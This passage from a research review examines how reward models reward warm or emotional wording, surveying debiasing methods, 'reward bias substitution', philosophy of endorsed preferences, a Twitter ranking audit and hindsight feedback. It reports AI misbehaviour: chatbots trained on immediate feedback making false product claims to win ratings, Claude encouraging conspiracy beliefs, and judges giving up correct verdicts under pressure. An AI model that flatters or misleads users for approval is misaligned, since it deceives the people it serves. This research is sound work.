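Shinoda and colleagues use 500 examples to find the individual neurons (the units that produce a model's internal numbers) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with a feature. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value, so those neurons can no longer make two answers score differently. This estimates a controlled direct effect, a term from causal inference for the effect of the answer on the score with one of the pathways held constant.

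They applied this to length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, bold text and exclamation marks. The overall gains were tiny. FsfairX's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 86.7% to 86.8%, and a smaller model's rose from 89.0% to 89.1%. Both models became less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

Exclamation marks are the closest of the five to emotional tone. On pairs where the better answer had fewer of them, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%, apparently a difference of one pair. The simple length penalty, which doesn't measure exclamation marks, raised it to 77.3%. Much of the model's apparent preference for excited wording may therefore have come from a preference for longer answers.

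The neuron method looked better when the researchers used the corrected reward models to label data for training chatbots. With the smaller reward model, it improved a Llama chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised the adjusted rate more, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit features instead of neurons. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, to break the reward model's internal numbers into more interpretable parts. They compared 500 pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting, found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set those features to zero. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on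 questions where the wrong answer had the more attractive style.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to politeness, but their main results are about formatting. The reward model processes text through a series of layers, and most of the formatting features were in the first few. They edited only the first ten layers because the autoencoder no longer represented the model accurately in later ones. A model can detect bold text from a few symbols, but it may need to understand what a sentence means to recognise that it is kind. If reward models recognise kindness mainly in later layers, the method would miss much of that processing.

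In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build such features into the reward model from the start and calculate the score from them. If one of the features represented warmth, a developer could see how much it contributed to the score and reduce its effect.

### Reward models designed to ignore spurious features

Several teams train reward models to separate what should affect the score from what shouldn't. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to isolate the hidden variables behind people's real preferences, then trains the reward model on them. It proves that the variables can be isolated under certain assumptions.

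*Beyond Reward Hacking* aims for counterfactual invariance, which means that the score should not change when only the spurious feature changes. Since true counterfactual answers are hard to obtain, it enforces a weaker condition, that the information the reward model uses must be statistically independent of the feature. This can go wrong if the feature is related to quality. In the example where warm answers are right more often, a reward model that scores only correctness will rate them about 0.21 points higher on average. Making the averages equal would require penalizing warmth by that amount, even though the model was not biased toward it.

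These designs have mostly been tested on length and sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses "flattering but wrong" answers and reports that its model resisted them better than a standard reward model. This test is important, but its answers combine praise with error. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) represents sycophancy by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of a model's training answers. This opening contains no praise and agrees with no opinion, so the test measures whether a reward model can ignore a stock phrase.

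Nobody seems to have tested any of these corrections on warm wording while holding the advice fixed. The nearest tests are these:

| Correction | Closest test to emotional tone | Other features tested |
|---|---|---|
| Regression control (Chen and colleagues) | Positive and negative tone, with substance free to vary | Emojis, length, formatting |
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Agreeable or flattering rewrites | Length, lists, jargon, vagueness |
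| Discovered features (He and colleagues) | Restating the user's situation or feelings | Padding, formal style, confidence and others |
| Ties (Moya and colleagues) | Emojis | – |
| Swapped labels (Movva and colleagues) | None | Refusals |
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | Agreement with the user | Length, uncertainty, position, model style |
| Fixing neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | Exclamation marks | Length, paragraphs, repeated words, bold text |
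| Suppressing features (Sun and colleagues) | None in the main tests | Markdown formatting |

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction that works on a benchmark can still fail in training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalized length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice scores did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers call this side effect "reward bias substitution."

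Removing a reward for warmth could have a similar effect. Suppose warmth and flattery each earn 0.20 points, and each starts out in 30% of answers, independently of the other. Training at β = 0.1 raises each to 76%. If the developer removes the bonus for warmth, warmth returns to 30%, and flattery stays at 76% as long as β is the same. But if the developer lets the policy move as far from its starting point as before, measured by KL divergence, flattery rises to 93%, because all of that movement now goes into flattery.

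Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if researchers know the true quality of every answer. The trained policy writes new answers, and the fixed set may contain few like them. Reber and colleagues found a possible example of such a failure in a reward model designed to fix several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for longer answers. By their estimates, the length bias had shrunk less than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complex answers.

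Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two policies, or to pick the best of many answers from each, and then measuring other features as well as the one removed. For warmth, those other features should include agreement, flattery, confidence and length, along with an independent check of accuracy.

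## How can the values people endorse be told apart from their immediate reactions?

Removing tone from a reward model makes sense only if tone isn't part of what makes an answer good. That may be true for the question about leftover rice, where the user mainly needs to know whether the food is safe. But suppose someone writes, "My father died on Sunday and I have to tell my children tonight. What should I say?" Accurate advice without sympathy would be a poor answer, and most people would probably still think so a month later.

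### Is tone part of a good answer?

Annotators may judge answers by different standards without realising it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't expose the difference. The developer can ask a clearer question if annotators disagree only about the word, but may have to let the model respond to them differently if they want different things from an answer.

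Some philosophers go further and argue that people can learn what matters from their feelings. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions contain judgements of value, so that grief includes the judgement that someone important is gone. On this view, a reader's anger at a dishonest landlord may be a correct perception of a wrong. In 1974, Jonathan Bennett gave a well-known example from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck sincerely believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong, but he feels too much sympathy to turn him in. Huck does the right thing by following his sympathy instead of his principles, so a method that always put considered principles above feelings would have given the wrong answer.

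The opposing worry is that people often approve of things they would later disown. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare; for distorted beliefs, they made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

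The regrets and the ratings come from different sets of conversations, so they don't show that people regretted the replies they had approved. The problem also went well beyond tone, since Claude had written whole messages and judged people's characters. The researchers accept that some users may want to defer to an AI.

### What it means to stand by a preference

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Similarly, a user might enjoy flattery but wish it didn't affect their judgement. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a desire gives someone a reason to act only if they can endorse it on reflection.

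Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. Someone may wish they were less moved by sympathy only because they were raised to despise it, much as Huck was ashamed of helping Jim because of how he was raised.

Another approach is to ask people later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The result depends on when they are asked, and it can be misleading if the AI has changed those preferences along the way. Later approval is weak evidence of what a person values unless they also have accurate information. In *Who's in Charge?*, most of the users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement went on believing them and expressed no regret.

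A rough test for preference data is to have annotators repeat a comparison a week later, with the facts in front of them and time to think. Suppose they first chose the warm answer about rice over the plain one 60% of the time. If they still do, the reward model's bonus for warmth reflects a preference they stand by. If the figure falls to 50%, the bonus came from their first reaction.

Ghafouri and colleagues list further signs of a genuine preference. It should stay the same when the wording changes, predict what the person does and fit with their related attitudes. Many choices fail the first test. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". But a preference could pass all three tests without being endorsed, as when someone consistently enjoys flattery but wishes they didn't.

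### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host can't tell whether the guest would like more or would prefer the bowl to disappear.

They model a user of a social media platform as two decision-makers. An impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to each post or video and automatically moves on to the next if the current one appeals to it. When it has no interest, a deliberate one, "system 2", decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

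- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. System 2 gains v − W per item until it has had enough, after 1/(1 − q) items on average. System 1 may then keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

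items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't visit at all. Here are three cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay can't tell the last two rows apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits grow to ten items, where the benefit is zero. Making the content any more moreish than that causes the user to quit altogether. In this case, the content that holds people longest is worth nothing to them, even if the platform wants to make them happy.

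Moreishness isn't always bad. In another of the researchers' examples, content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, and the user's benefit rises at first and then falls. Warmth in a chatbot might work the same way, since some sympathy could improve the advice while constant praise would only keep people in the chat.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones, a claim that Watson questioned. Their model also describes how long people stay rather than which of two answers they prefer. But the same difficulty applies to preference data, because a choice doesn't show which system produced it, so developers need other evidence, such as what people say they want.

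### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose, based on predicted actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

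These are the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
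| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm chose political tweets that were much angrier than the ones readers would have seen without it, and readers wanted them less. Because both sets depended partly on whom people followed, a preference for following angry accounts can't easily explain the difference. This makes the audit stronger evidence about ranking than the earlier correlations between moral-emotional words and retweets.

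The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's selection, and more happiness. So asking people what they wanted replaced some negative emotion with positive emotion, rather than removing emotion.

The third timeline also contained less hostility between political groups, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. People may stand by some of their hostility toward the other side, or a quick survey may not make them reflect on it. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

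This part of the study was exploratory, and the team could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect because annotators already answer a direct question about which reply is better, so their choices may be closer to the survey answers than to retweets. The gap between what they choose and what they endorse could be smaller than it is on Twitter.

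### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback given right after a conversation rewards a chatbot for making users optimistic. A shopper, for example, may be happy with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy until the television arrives. Their method, hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do next and how it would turn out before asking for feedback. Even an imperfect simulation stops the chatbot from improving its rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

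The team trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two services. They trained one version of the assistant on choices made before the customer knew the outcome and another on choices made afterwards. They then had 200 people use the two assistants across ten scenarios.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
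|---|---|---|
| Rating right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying something that lacks a required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item. Right after deciding, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice.

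This is the clearest evidence here that immediate approval can differ from later approval, and that training on later approval helps. But the experiment concerned false claims, such as describing a television as 8K when it wasn't. Liang and colleagues did not separate tone from accuracy, so they haven't shown that hindsight reduces the influence of emotional wording. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the other version and 0.685 before training.

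Hindsight would probably help with the rice question, because a user who got food poisoning would find the warm but wrong answer much less attractive. It is less useful for the question about telling children of a death, where the user would still have to judge whether the sympathy was worth having, with no later fact to settle it.

### Separate ratings and written reasons

A developer could ask annotators to rate tone and accuracy separately, then train on each rating or combine them with chosen weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes accuracy ratings independent of tone. The closest evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants rated the answers they had chosen on seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety.

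*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed these ratings from 1,396 people. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. They weren't necessarily mistaken, since longer answers may contain more information. Models that scored well on one quality also tended to score well on the others (an average correlation of 0.92). Some models may be better on every quality, or participants may have let one overall impression affect every rating, as students did with the warm and cold teacher.

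Annotators' written reasons might reveal more. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with features their method had found without using the explanations. An LLM judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features most active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations therefore contain information about how the answers differed, but they may leave out what caused the choice.

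PRISM participants also reported how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that people who said they had chosen an answer for its factuality usually also rated it as factual (a standardised association of 0.55). These stated reasons were only weakly related to measurable features of the text, such as length (0.045), and showed no clear relationship with positive sentiment or validating phrases. People seem to report their impressions of an answer fairly well, but not which features of the text produced them.

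People sometimes invent reasons for their choices afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is associated with Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" for a claim it made about the brightness of the morning star.

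The experiment shows that a fluent reason doesn't prove that someone endorses a choice, or even that they made it. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came afterwards and some explanations described the answer the person had really chosen. No one has shown that having to write a reason makes annotators less responsive to warmth.

### Judges that explain themselves

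A related idea is to have an AI judge write its reasons. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called Con-J from a small Qwen model. The model wrote several judgements of each pair of responses, with reasons for each judgement, and the team trained it to prefer the judgements whose verdict matched the human choice.

To test Con-J's resistance to bias, the researchers took maths questions with one right and one wrong answer and planted a misleading pattern in the training data. GPT-4o either made the right answers more conversational and the wrong ones more formal, or padded the right answers with repetition. The researchers then reversed the pattern in the test. Con-J did better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same biased data. It also did much better than a version of Con-J trained without reasons once the pattern covered more than about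 a fifth of the training data for style, or a third for padding.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a judge is less free to rely on shortcuts if it must also learn to give reasons. However, the biases were in style and length, not emotion, and maths gives a judge something definite to check. The reasons also became less consistent with the verdicts as training continued. In one case, the judge, Con-J, picked the answer with the correct calculation, but its reasons left out the other answer's arithmetic error.

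Later tests indicate that having its written reasons in view can help a model judge keep track of its verdict but offers little protection against pressure. Wu calmly told each of 15 newer language models that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always objected. Four of the models became much easier to mislead when they had first given only a choice without reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. When the experimenter pushed the models to give up their real choice, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. Wu did not test emotional wording in the answers.

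### Deliberation and values stated in advance

Discussion gives people time and new information, and its effects are measurable. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines three events in which small groups discussed policy and answered surveys before and after. Two events had control groups that answered the same surveys. For the third, an LLM labelled each statement in the transcripts for its position, how well the speaker justified it and whether it added anything new.

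This design can show that opinions changed and which contributions accompanied the change, but not whether emotion had less influence. The labels don't cover emotional tone, and they count anecdotes as a form of justification, so they wouldn't reveal whether a group changed its mind because one member told a moving story.

People can also reflect with an AI guide. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help users put their values into words, on the theory that people often form preferences by reflecting on them. The instructions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid the guide to praise, validate or criticise a participant's position. This is sensible, because a guide that warmly approved of some values could produce the bias it was meant to remove. Whether such reflection would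 change how people choose between warm and plain answers is a separate question.

Another option is to decide on the principles first and judge answers by them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a written list of principles. This keeps an annotator's passing mood from affecting each comparison, but the model still has to interpret the principles. The principles can also introduce the same problem, as when Claude's grading rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views.

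*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting principles from the public in a "moral graph". Each link in the graph records which of two values people judge wiser in a particular situation. For example, the graph could rank comfort above completeness when someone is grieving, but the reverse when they ask about food safety. Warmth would then count where people think it should. But a moral graph records judgements about values, not choices between answers, so it doesn't by itself show that tone has lost its influence. Attractive wording might also sway people's choices between values, as it can between answers.

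Values stated in advance may also be too abstract to predict what people reward. Before using any chatbots, PRISM participants rated how important the seven qualities were to them. Chen and colleagues matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as cautious phrases for safety. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not clearly give more credit for the matching feature. But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality, so their stated priorities were related to their ratings, and the text features were probably poor measures of the qualities.

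Specific requests were more informative about specific features. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Such feedback was also the only personal information that clearly improved predictions of people's choices, though it raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points over a general model's 65.8%. Asking people "Do you want sympathy when you ask a factual question?" might therefore reveal more than asking how much they value helpfulness. PRISM's survey had no question about warmth, so its data can't show whether people's answers about warmth would match their choices.
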